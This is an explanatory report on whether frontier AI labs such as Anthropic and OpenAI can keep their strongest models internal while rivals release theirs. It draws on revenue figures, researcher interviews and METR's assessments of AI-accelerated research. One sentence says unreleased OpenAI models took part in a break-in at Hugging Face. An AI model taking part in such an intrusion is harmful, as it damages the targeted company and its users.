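# Can one AI lab keep its best model to itself while its rivals release theirs?

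## What it means for a lab to withhold its best model

Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are closed AI labs. A closed lab develops frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability any developer has reached, and keeps their weights secret. The weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model processes information, and anyone who has them can run the model. Customers pay to use a model, or a product built on it, without receiving the weights. By autumn 2026, people at both companies were arguing over whether customers should still have access to the strongest models.

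The argument became public on 24 November 2026, when Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios, in *AI employees sound alarm*, that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sold and had struggled to make them safe enough for the public. People at the two labs and in the wider research community were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal deployment, meaning a lab's use of its own model for its own work. Some wanted to stop training new models altogether.

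Mills drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, and quoted them without names. That many sources are good evidence that a debate is going on, but weaker evidence that the models are too dangerous to release, since readers cannot examine the tests behind that claim. The Brazilian magazine Exame pointed out the same day, in *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had announced a general halt to releases, and that OpenAI had released two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, only a week earlier. Sceptics also suspect that the warnings serve the labs' own interests. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They've Built Something So Dangerous They Can't Control* (2026), a hostile retelling of the Axios story, linked it to Anthropic's stock-market listing a few days before and to both labs' lobbying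 for shared limits. It also repeated the charge that such scares help to keep competitors out of the industry.

Mills printed replies from both companies' spokespeople, and neither disputed that the debate was taking place. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's questioned withholding models as a remedy, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said Anthropic's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of a model, and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. A break-in the previous July supports the point about internal use. Unreleased OpenAI models took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and no customer had access to the strongest of them.

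### From training to sale

A closed lab earns money most directly by selling access to its models. People subscribe to an app such as ChatGPT, and businesses pay to send requests to a model through a programming interface, often to build their own products. Cloud companies handle some of these sales and take a share. According to the Reuters reporting in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, Anthropic counts everything customers pay as revenue before passing part of it to partners such as Amazon and Google, while OpenAI counts only what remains after it has paid Microsoft. This makes the two companies' revenue figures hard to compare. Under either method, a model that stays inside the lab brings in nothing from customers, and any return has to come from how the lab's own staff use it.

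Developers begin a new model with pretraining, a long stage in which it learns patterns from a very large body of data. Then, in reinforcement learning, they give the model tests and reward it for passing them. Staff examine the model next, and they can start using it for coding and research before the examination is finished. This internal period is normal. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary written more than a year before the Axios report, said it lasted months for each of the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini.

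After that, the lab may give access to a small set of vetted outside users (a restricted release) or to any paying customer through an app or a programming interface (a general release). Internal deployment usually continues after either one. If the lab does neither, internal deployment is the model's only use.

### Four ways to withhold, and how pacing differs

Withholding means keeping a finished, usable model from general customers, for whatever reason. A lab can do this in four ways, which news reports often fail to distinguish.

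A lab can delay the release. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because, in the words of its head of safety systems, it "didn't quite meet the bar". A delay implies that the lab still plans to sell the model, but it can continue after the lab has dropped that plan, because newer models soon replace frontier models. GPT-6.2 Astra was on sale seven weeks after the announcement, and customers who can buy a later version have little reason to wait for an earlier one.

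A lab can restrict the release to vetted users. These users pay and report faults, and the lab can monitor what they do, but it can't sell the model to most of the market. Anthropic and OpenAI both limited access in this way when they first released the models with the strongest hacking abilities, according to Freedom Bunker.

A lab can keep its best model to itself and sell only products built on it. Business Today's *Stop training new models* reports that some insiders favour this approach, with outsiders getting applications for business, science or mathematics. For example, a company might pay for a service that checks proofs but be unable to use the underlying model for anything else. The lab keeps some income and limits what customers can misuse and what rivals can learn. How much income it keeps depends on how many of the model's uses it can turn into products itself, since thousands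 of other firms would do that work after a general release.

A lab can also choose never to release the model in any form. One example dates from 2022. In the autumn of 2026, METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that measures AI capabilities, studied Anthropic's internal models, including one it lists as "Unreleased 2022", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Mills's sources were debating whether to make permanent withholding the rule for the strongest models.

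Withholding a model that already exists is different from pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of more capable models. A lab can do either without the other, for example by training at full speed and releasing nothing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for pacing in September 2026 and added that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

The press has not always distinguished delaying a model's training from withholding its release. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would put off pretraining its next model from November to January. The Associated Press story, which WPXI ran as *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, described a training delay of at least six weeks. The CNN story, which Scripps News ran as *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*,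 opened with a pause in the general release of new advanced models and mentioned the training delay second. A company can do both at once, but delaying pretraining postpones every use of the model, inside the lab and out, while pausing a release leaves the lab's staff with a tool that its customers lack.

Anthropic also announced that day that it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. This measure fits neither description well, because it withholds the model from Anthropic's own research.

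### The release gap and the lead

Two measures of time help show what a lab loses by withholding its best model. The release gap is how many months of progress separate the lab's best internal model from its best generally released one. The lead is how long the nearest rival needs to match the lab's best model.

Three recent Anthropic models serve as an example. METR studied them under the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and The Indian Express gives the months in which their training ended. The October entry below is hypothetical, added to illustrate the lead.

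| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Anthropic finishes training Model 2 |
| August–September | Anthropic finishes training Model 3 |
| September–October | Anthropic finishes training Model 4 |
| October | A rival three months behind would now match Model 2 |
| 5 November | METR publishes its findings, with all three models still unreleased |

The release gap is the difference between the best model Anthropic sells and the best one it has internally, which is probably Model 4. Anthropic also kept releasing other models after it got Model 2, so the more than three months it had been able to use Model 2 by 5 November don't measure the gap. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025. At that speed, a model three months ahead of the public one has a lead that would have taken nearly six months to build at the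 earlier rate, so the release gap can widen even if the wait for each release stays the same.

Withholding Anthropic's model keeps that level of capability off the market only until October, when the hypothetical rival finishes its own model and can sell it. In the story that WPXI ran, Amodei says American labs are usually a few months apart at most, and usually lead Chinese models by no more than six to twelve months. He was arguing that a six-week delay is a real sacrifice, which gave him a reason to make these leads sound small, and he presumably cannot see his rivals' unreleased models. If he is roughly right, the ordinary months of internal testing already use up a good part of a typical lead.

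### Why the choice is contested

A lab can use a withheld model to speed up its own research out of public view. Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. These figures come from informal polls and interviews, and people judge their own productivity badly. The benchmark trend is firmer evidence, though METR's estimates range from 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier rate, and METR attributed most of the speed-up in October 2026 to AI with considerable uncertainty.

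It seems an outsider could have worked out a good deal of the pace from released models alone. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding the internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. That increase is small compared with the width of METR's range. He thinks it matters more than its size suggests, because a sceptic looking only at public models could still attribute the change to a single jump, and that explanation no longer works once the internal models are included.

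The causes of the acceleration are much better hidden. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but thought that publishing the details would show others how to go faster.

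Outsiders also learn about a lab's models late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, sixteen weeks after that date, and by then Anthropic had trained at least two more models.

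Releasing a model is also risky because its paying customers can include criminals and competitors. A competitor can distill the model without access to its weights by sending it many requests and training its own model on the outputs, which gives the new model some of the original's capability. It can also use the released model to help develop its own products. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, a dispute that the Greek site Liberal.gr covered in *Η Anthropic διακόπτει την πρόσβαση της OpenAI στα μοντέλα Claude*. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had used Anthropic's coding tools before the release of GPT-5, violating terms that forbid using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI called its use normal industry practice, and Anthropic continued to allow it access for evaluation and safety work.

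Keeping a model internal does not protect it from theft. AI Frontiers argues that a foreign power trying to reach the front of the field, rather than follow close behind, would have to steal internal models soon after training, which makes the newest ones the most attractive targets. The commentary also argues that security firms could use a new model in the months before its release to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get anything comparable. This would require a restricted release, because defenders outside the lab can't use a model that never leaves it.

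There are three views on what a lab can do with its best model when rivals release theirs. One is that competition forces the lab to release it, because otherwise the lab will lose customers, money and staff to a rival that sells a model nearly as good. Another is that the model is worth more inside the lab, where it speeds up work on its successors and competitors can't use or copy it. The third is that labs can hold back only if they do so together. Anthropic has argued that developers could benefit from legally enforceable ways for competitors to coordinate the development and release of more powerful models, as eWeek reported in *Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

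## The view that competition forces release

A lab that keeps its best model to itself still needs something to sell, and its rivals can sell something better. People who believe that competition forces release accept that a lab can wait weeks or even a few months to release its best model. They doubt that it can wait much longer, because customers would switch to a rival, investors would lower their valuation of the lab, and researchers would rather work where the public uses what they build. Most of the evidence concerns customers, because Anthropic had to publish its accounts before listing on the stock market in November 2026.

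### The months in which a model pays for itself

Dean W. Ball, a policy writer and former White House adviser on AI, made the commercial argument in June 2026, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes on his blog. A lab spends an enormous sum on training before it can sell the model. According to Ball, it earns back "a significant fraction" of that cost in the few months after release, while the model is still among the best on the market. Then competitors catch up and margins shrink. If competitors keep to their own timetable, a lab that delays its release loses some of its profitable months rather than postponing them. Ball thought that even a week's delay mattered.

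Ball was writing about a government that limits who may use American models, and such a limit can in principle apply to every American lab. A lab that holds back by choice can't count on its rivals being limited too, so his reasoning applies to it more strongly. He also gave a reason to doubt that a restricted release would bring in enough money. He wrote that nobody is spending $100 billion on a data centre to serve a hundred approved firms; the companies building data centres assume they can sell American AI services to more or less the whole world.

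AI prices have fallen so fast that a lab could lose revenue by delaying a release. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* cites an estimate by Morningstar, an investment research company, of the price of having AI process a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance. The price fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026. If the fall was steady, it was about 15% a month, so a lab that held a model back for three months would face a price nearly 40% lower. The best models probably hold their price better, because for a while nobody else sells the same performance. Even so, OpenAI cut the price of one of its flagship models by 80% in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September.

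### What Anthropic earns from its newest models

Ball gave no figures in that passage, but Anthropic has since published some in its S-1, the prospectus a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1* quotes Anthropic as saying that model versions released in the six months to 30 September 2026 "accounted for over 80% of our revenue" in the last three of those months. The oldest of those models came out in April, and some had been on sale for only a few weeks.

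An ordinary software company can build a product once and sell it for years. OnlyCFO points out that Anthropic has to keep paying for new models to keep its existing revenue, and that its stated profit margins leave out this cost. Azhar (2026) likewise concludes in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* that new models seem to trigger Anthropic's growth.

The quarterly revenue below comes from Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* gives the operating results for the second and third quarters. The first-quarter result is calculated from the second-quarter result and Anthropic's operating loss of $693 million for the half-year.

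| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the quarter before | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $4.73bn | – | about $1.67bn loss |
| April–June | $11.56bn | 144% | $974m profit |
| July–September | $16.96bn | 47% | $567m loss |

Some reports published before Anthropic amended the filing put third-quarter growth at 45%, because they used an earlier revenue figure of about $16.8 billion.

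Over 80% of the third quarter's revenue is at least $13.6 billion, but Anthropic would not have lost all of that by withholding its new models. Many customers move from the previous version of Claude when a new one comes out, and they would have spent part of that money on an older version if the new one had not been released. The size of that part cannot be determined from the filing.

The figure also covers every new version, whether or not it was Anthropic's best model. Anthropic had its largest quarter so far without releasing Model 2, which it had finished training in July. Its customers evidently wanted something new, and Anthropic could give them that without selling them its best model. A lab can do this as long as its second-best model is about as good as the best its rivals sell.

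### What a three-month delay costs

Suppose a lab spends $5 billion developing a model and expects sales of $10 billion over the following year, with $8 billion coming in the first six months, before a rival matches the model, and $2 billion in the next six. Running the model for customers costs a quarter of revenue. If the lab delays the release by three months and the rival's model still arrives on its original date, the lab loses half of its six-month lead and $4 billion in sales, or about $300 million for each week of delay.

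The numbers in this example are invented. Anthropic's figure can't be used for the 80%, because it measures the share of one quarter's revenue that came from new models, and revenue over a model's lifetime could follow a different pattern.

| What happens | Revenue | After running costs | After development costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab releases on time | $10bn | $7.5bn | $2.5bn profit |
| It releases three months late and sells nothing in the meantime | $6bn | $4.5bn | $0.5bn loss |
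| It releases three months late, but an older model keeps half of the missing sales | $8bn | $6bn | $1bn profit |
| It releases three months late, and so does the rival | $10bn | $7.5bn | $2.5bn profit, three months later |

Ball's argument is strongest for a lab whose customers go elsewhere during a delay. For that lab, a delay of one quarter turns a good profit into a loss. If an older model keeps half of the sales, the delay still costs the lab 60% of its profit, but the new model earns back its cost. The harm from a delay therefore depends largely on whether customers would keep paying for what the lab already sells.

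### Whether customers would stay

Customers can leave easily, at least technically. The developer Lasn explains in *Anthropic Has No Moat* that a business using Claude sends it text and gets text back, while the business's software, instructions and data stay on its own computers. To try another company's model, a programmer may need to change only the address that receives the requests and the name of the model. Few customers have to wait for a contract to end. According to Lasn, 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was pay-as-you-go. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), citing the prospectus in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, report that five customers supplied about a quarter of total revenue, so losing a few of them could do visible damage.

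Some large customers have already moved work away from Anthropic. Lasn reports that Meta cut its staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from about 60,000 to 30,000, mostly by moving them to its own tools. He is arguing one side and takes most of his figures from other people's reporting, but he names his sources and the figures show a consistent trend.

One objection is that switching models takes more than changing a line of code. A company has to test the new model on its own work, satisfy its security department and get its staff used to working differently, and it may not bother if the rival model is only slightly better. Anthropic's customers look loyal. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, a group of customers who spent $100 on Claude a year earlier were spending about $900 by September 2026, even after counting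 those who had cut back or left.

However, Anthropic kept releasing new models during that year. Customers who stay with a supplier that keeps improving may leave one that has stopped. A company can also spend nine times as much on Claude as before while increasing its spending on ChatGPT. According to Lasn, Morningstar values Anthropic at $1.7 trillion but does not count switching costs among the company's protections against competition.

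The closest thing to a test of this view came in the third quarter, when Anthropic's growth slowed. The blogger Zvi thinks this happened because its models had become less attractive than its rivals'. Users disliked three versions of Claude Opus in a row, some had trouble with the data-retention terms of another model, Fable, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* raises another possibility, compatible with the first, that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products was nearing saturation.

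If Zvi is right, customers responded to a weaker product within a quarter, which supports the view that competition forces release. But the response was mild, since Anthropic still added $5.4 billion of quarterly revenue in the summer, compared with $6.8 billion in the spring. Its growth rate fell more sharply, from 144% to 47%, mainly because the company had become so much bigger. When Anthropic fell slightly behind for three months, it kept its customers but gained new business more slowly. It seems reasonable to expect something similar if a lab withholds its best model for a short time.

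### Whether older and cheaper models could carry the revenue

A lab might also hope to support itself with its existing models, since most work doesn't need the best one available. Customers increasingly agree that it doesn't, and Lasn gives two examples. Revolut, a financial technology company, now gives about 2,000 engineers a Chinese model, GLM 5.3, by default and keeps Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex for the problems GLM can't handle. AT&T cut the cost of some tasks by as much as 56% by sending them to cheaper models, with a 2% loss of quality.

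These customers are a bad sign for a lab that wants to sell an older model. They sent their easy work to cheap models from other companies but kept paying Anthropic for the hard work, where its best products still had an advantage. Vercel, which routes developers' requests to many models, saw the same split. TechCentral reports that open models, which anyone can download and run, processed more than half of the text on the platform in August, up from 13% in April, though Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the money.

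The research institute Epoch AI estimates that open models are about four months behind closed ones on average, a figure TechCentral also cites. A lab that sold only models at least four months old would therefore be competing with products that cost little more than the chips needed to run them. It could keep its customers by cutting its prices to match, but it would lose most of the revenue. Morningstar's analysts, who are otherwise optimistic about Anthropic, see a similar danger even if the company withholds nothing. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*, they warn that cheaper products could become good enough for many customers and limit what Anthropic can charge.

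A restricted release might protect more income than Ball's remark about a hundred firms implies. Anthropic earned around $8.3 billion from five customers in nine months, so in principle it could sell its strongest model to a handful of buyers and still earn a great deal. Anthropic hasn't named those five, but its largest customers in 2025 included Cursor and GitHub Copilot, which build other companies' models into programming tools and sell those tools to large numbers of developers. Customers like these spend so much because many people use the model through them, and a restricted release would have to prevent that wide use.

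### Bills that arrive whatever the lab releases

Anthropic has promised to pay for computing power years in advance, expecting its sales to keep growing. Reports give different totals because they count different things. TechCentral's figure of at least $417 billion covers only what Anthropic must pay regardless of how its business does. Muppidi and Hirsch count up to $807 billion, including contracts Anthropic can cancel, such as a lease of computing power from SpaceX that it can end from 2027 with 90 days' notice. According to Financial Express, the amended filing gives about $895.4 billion in commitments as of 30 September.

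Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives a slightly higher total, $900.9 billion, with about half due by the end of 2030, or roughly $105 billion a year. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year. The company has to grow a good deal just to pay for its computers, and using chips for research instead of for customers would not reduce their cost.

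However, Anthropic could afford to withhold its new models for several months, even on pessimistic assumptions about its customers. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Its stock-market listing was due to bring in about $79.4 billion, and a sale of shares to other companies at the same time raised another $26 billion. The total is about $237 billion, less anything it has spent since June. Losing all the revenue that new models earned in the third quarter would have used up about 6% of that. Anthropic couldn't withhold its models for years, because $237 billion would cover little more than two years of its computing bills.

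Few labs have reserves like these, and a smaller one with similar habits would reach its limit much sooner.

### What investors reward

Investors can't try out a model that a lab keeps to itself. They judge the lab mostly by its products and sales, and they have rewarded Anthropic generously for both. Weber and Renbarger (2025), in *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap*, report that Anthropic set out to raise $5 billion in 2025 and raised $13 billion, at a valuation of $183 billion. They attribute this to its revenue, which Anthropic expected to grow ninefold that year. By June 2026 investors valued the company at $965 billion. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* noted that this valuation was based on the assumption that very fast growth would continue.

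Investors also quickly lowered their expectations of Anthropic. TechCentral reports that shareholders were talking of a $2 trillion valuation in mid-August, and that slower growth in the third quarter brought this down to around $1.5 trillion. Investors were losing enthusiasm for AI companies in general that autumn, so Anthropic's results can't explain the whole drop. Still, if withholding a model led to an equally slow quarter, investors would see the slower growth but would have to take the lab's word for how good the model was.

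A stock listing makes this pressure more regular. A private company can wait to raise money until it has something to show, but a listed one reports its results every quarter and its share price changes every day. In The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026), Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, says of the shares that "the first year will test the price". PitchBook expects 2027 to be the weakest year in its forecast. Existing shareholders will be allowed to sell in stages around the time of Anthropic's first earnings reports, so that would be an awkward time for the company to announce that it is not selling its best model.

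Even so, shareholders have little power to make Anthropic release anything, because its seven founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on most matters. According to TechCentral, Anthropic warned buyers in its prospectus that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. On the day of the listing, Amodei said that Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its systems and that "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

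A chief executive can easily say this on a day when the shares are rising, but eleven days later Anthropic put off training its next model and, by CNN's account, paused the general release of new advanced ones. That decision was commercially risky, and Anthropic made it after it had listed and raised its money. OpenAI is in a weaker position because it has yet to sell its shares to the public. It plans to wait until 2027 to list, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, and the success of Anthropic's share sale gives it a reason to hurry.

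### What keeps researchers

The argument about staff rests more on inference than on evidence. Researchers presumably like to see people use their work, and a released model lets outsiders recognise what they have achieved. Much of their pay can also come in shares, so it depends on the lab's commercial success. Anthropic's listing made thousands of its employees millionaires, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. If withholding a model kept the share price down, those employees would be poorer and more tempted by a rival's offer.

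The best-known departures had other causes. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they worried about safety. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about AI, spent the day of the listing at a protest outside its headquarters, where he called for a ban on self-improving AI. These are a few prominent people, and someone who moves to a rival for more interesting products doesn't make the news. But their departures suggest that a lab can also lose staff by moving too fast. In November, some lab employees were among those who wanted to keep the strongest models inside the labs.

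A stronger internal model can also give researchers a reason to stay. Even if Anthropic's staff overestimate how much its best internal model helps them, anyone who left for a rival would lose a tool that nobody outside Anthropic can use. After a general release, the rival's researchers could use it too unless Anthropic blocked them, and this reason to stay would mostly disappear. Withholding its best model may therefore help a lab keep people who care mainly about research, at least while it can afford the computing power they need.

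## The view that the best model is worth more inside the lab

A lab needs chips to run its best model, whether for its own researchers or for customers. People who expect labs to withhold their best models think a lab gains more by using those chips for its own research, and that selling a model also helps rivals catch up. In their view, a rival's release doesn't change this much, because a lab that reaches the next model sooner can win back the customers it lost.

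Many of these arguments come from AI researchers. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and asked whether labs would sell or keep models good enough to speed up AI research.

### Chips that can't do two jobs

A chip answering a customer's request can't run an experiment at the same time. Ten of the 25 researchers raised this trade-off. One, who used to work at a frontier lab, suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. If that's right, a lab would have to charge customers ten times what the computing costs to gain as much from selling it.

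That ratio can't hold for every chip a lab has. The lab will run its most promising experiments first, and its staff have limited time to read the results, so each extra chip is worth less to its research than the last. Suppose a chip costs $3 an hour and earns $6 an hour serving customers. Suppose also that when the lab has 10,000 chips on research, an extra one replaces $30 of salaries an hour, and that this value halves each time the number of research chips doubles. At 50,000 research chips, an extra one is worth $6 an hour, the same as a customer pays. A lab with 80,000 chips would then use 50,000 for research and 30,000 to serve customers.

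These numbers are invented, but any lab whose research has diminishing returns will reach a similar point. A shortage of chips gives the lab a reason to sell less, but only in extreme cases to stop selling altogether. The shortage also doesn't determine which model the lab should sell. If the lab keeps its best model and serves an older one to the same customers, it saves chips only if the older model needs less computing power for each answer. The saving is largest when the best model is very big and takes a lot of computing power to run.

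Parekh (2026), in *The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It*, describes a 36-hour research run that used 31 million tokens, the fragments of text labs use to measure a model's work. As a rough comparison, a customer using a $200-a-month plan to its limit would get about 3 million in the same time. At list prices the run would cost about $1,250, which is cheap next to a researcher's pay if it produces anything useful. These figures don't show how often such runs produce something useful, or how a lab actually divides its chips.

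### What a release gives to rivals

The most common reason for withholding a model, given in 12 of the interviews, was that releasing it would help competitors. Suppose a lab is three months ahead of its rival and has a model that makes AI research 50% faster. If the lab keeps the model to itself, over the next six months it makes nine months' worth of ordinary progress and its rival makes six, so its lead grows from three months to six. If it sells the model on the first day and the rival uses it, both make nine months' worth and the lead stays at three months.

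The example overstates the benefit of withholding because it gives the rival no AI help of its own. A rival three months behind presumably has an internal model that is nearly as good, and would gain only a little from renting a better one. It might still want to rent one. Anthropic complained that OpenAI's staff were using its coding tools, which suggests that even a lab with strong models finds a competitor's useful. But a lab can try to stop a few known rivals by cutting off their accounts, as Anthropic did, and keep selling to everyone else.

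Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, is harder to prevent this way, because a company can send its requests through accounts that look like ordinary customers'. Worries about capabilities spreading, including through distillation and misuse, came up in six interviews. If a lab counts on a few profitable months before competitors catch up, distillation shortens that period, which starts as soon as the model goes on sale.

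How much a lab can protect by withholding its best model depends on how quickly its rivals would match it anyway. Three interviews included the objection that secrets don't last, because researchers change jobs, spies steal them, and other labs make the same discoveries independently. If a competitor will match the model in three months without copying it, withholding can prevent at most three months of copying.

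### Selling products instead of the model

A lab can also distill its own large model into a smaller one and sell that. A PhD student whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected labs to do this, partly because the large model would be uneconomical to serve and partly because releasing it "risks distillation". Customers would get a cheaper model with some of the large one's ability, and rivals could copy only the weaker model.

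The journalist Alex Kantrowitz went further in July 2026 and argued that labs may stop selling access to their best models and sell only what they build with them. In Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, he writes that if one or two labs are far ahead, they should sell access at a high markup. If several labs are level, access becomes cheap, and the profits go to the companies with the best products and the computing power to run them. He thought OpenAI and Anthropic were in between, with a narrow lead, but that Chinese open models and heavy spending by Google, Meta and SpaceX meant there might soon be five, six or seven labs at the top.

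He wrote that the best move for a lab in that position may be to "pull up the ladder" and use its strongest models to build products that competitors can't build with older ones. Both companies were already moving towards products, Anthropic with Claude Code and Claude Design and OpenAI with a ChatGPT app that includes its coding tool, Codex. If they will compete on products anyway, they may as well do it while they have better tools than anyone else.

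Kantrowitz argues that a lab with a narrow lead loses little by not selling access to its best model, because that access will soon sell for little anyway. People usually treat a narrow lead as a reason to release quickly, before rivals catch up. The argument works only if the lab can finish a product within its lead, and if customers stay with that product after a rival has an equally good model. A company that has organised its work around a piece of software may well stay, even if it could easily switch the underlying model.

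Putting the model inside a product doesn't always keep competitors from learning from it. A proof-checking service could return a short verdict, from which a competitor would learn very little, but a coding assistant has to hand over the code it writes, and that code is useful training material. The lab can better protect its best model by using it to build the software and then running the finished product on a weaker model.

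Kantrowitz himself expected the policy to be very unpopular and wrote that it "would also likely demolish their API revenue", the money businesses pay for direct access through a programming interface. He saw that as a serious problem for companies preparing to list their shares. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, rejected the idea in an interview that same week, saying, "I want to put that in everyone's hands," and called concentrated power over AI terrifying. Altman had a commercial reason to reassure businesses that build on OpenAI's models, so his answer is weak evidence of what the company would do under pressure. Kantrowitz granted that the scenario might seem unlikely but thought financial pressure could make it real.

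Another objection, made in four of the researchers' interviews, is that a lab doesn't know enough about other industries to find all the good uses for its model. A researcher at a frontier lab said the labs have "incredibly less domain expertise in every other field apart from AI". The owner of a shopping centre usually rents out the shops instead of running them for much the same reason. The case for keeping the model is stronger in a business like share trading, where an advantage shrinks as more people have it. But most customers can still benefit from a model that others use too, and a lab that turns them away gives up income it probably can't replace by doing their work itself.

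### What the 25 researchers expected

Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. They found seven people by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement", eight through workshops at two large AI conferences, and ten through professional contacts and snowball sampling, in which people already interviewed recommend others. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier labs, four had done so before, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

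Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Twenty gave a clear answer about whether labs would release models that can speed up AI research. Of these, ten expected labs to keep the models internal, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on factors such as the company or the government.

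These results measure slightly different things. Even if all six people with mixed answers were among the 17, at least one other person in that group must have expected release or given no clear answer. Someone can expect labs to keep more and more of their capability inside and still think they will sell a good deal of it. The figure of ten out of 20 is more relevant to whether a lab will withhold its best research model.

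The researchers gave these reasons:

| Reason | Interviews |
|---|---|
| **For keeping the model internal** | |
| Releasing it would help competitors | 12 |
| The lab needs its limited computing power for research | 10 |
| The capability could spread or fall into the wrong hands | 6 |
| **For releasing it** | |
| The lab needs revenue and investors | 10 |
| Governments would step in | 7 |
| The company's business model or culture favours release | 6 |
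| Outside customers can find more valuable uses | 4 |
| The knowledge would leak anyway | 3 |

One person could give reasons on both sides, so these aren't votes. The first author sorted the reasons without a second person to check the sorting, and the team used Claude to classify each person's overall position from the transcript.

The sample can show which arguments well-informed researchers find plausible, but it doesn't reliably show how many of them agree. Only about one in seven of those invited took part, and the recruiters looked for people who had already written or thought about AI improving itself. They also asked participants to suggest people who disagreed with them, which should have widened the range of opinions but not made the proportions more reliable. Even a random sample of 20 people would only narrow the true share who expect withholding to between roughly 30% and 70%.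 Research scientists also don't usually decide what a company sells, and the interviews took place about a year before Anthropic and OpenAI employees argued about this question over models they actually had.

### Mathematics from models nobody can buy

A lab that keeps its best model to itself has to persuade investors and recruits that the model is as good as the lab claims. Publishing mathematical proofs is a partial solution, because an outsider can check a proof without using the model that produced it. Labs often publish their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

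OpenAI did this several times in 2026. In February it ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems chosen by specialists (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after hearing from experts, the company thought at least five of its attempts were probably correct, but one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong. By August OpenAI had used an unfinished version of Astra on ten problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade, at a claimed cost of under $2,000 each. Willison called this a "flex" and noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

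OpenAI began selling Astra about a month later, so those results served as advance publicity for it. The largest batch, however, came from a model that nobody outside OpenAI could buy. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, after giving the model roughly 4,000 problems. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI said it was working to release the model but gave no date. OpenAI published shortened accounts of the model's reasoning for only ten of the groups, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* adds that it withheld the prompts and the model's name. Competitors could therefore see what the model had achieved but learn little about how to reproduce it.

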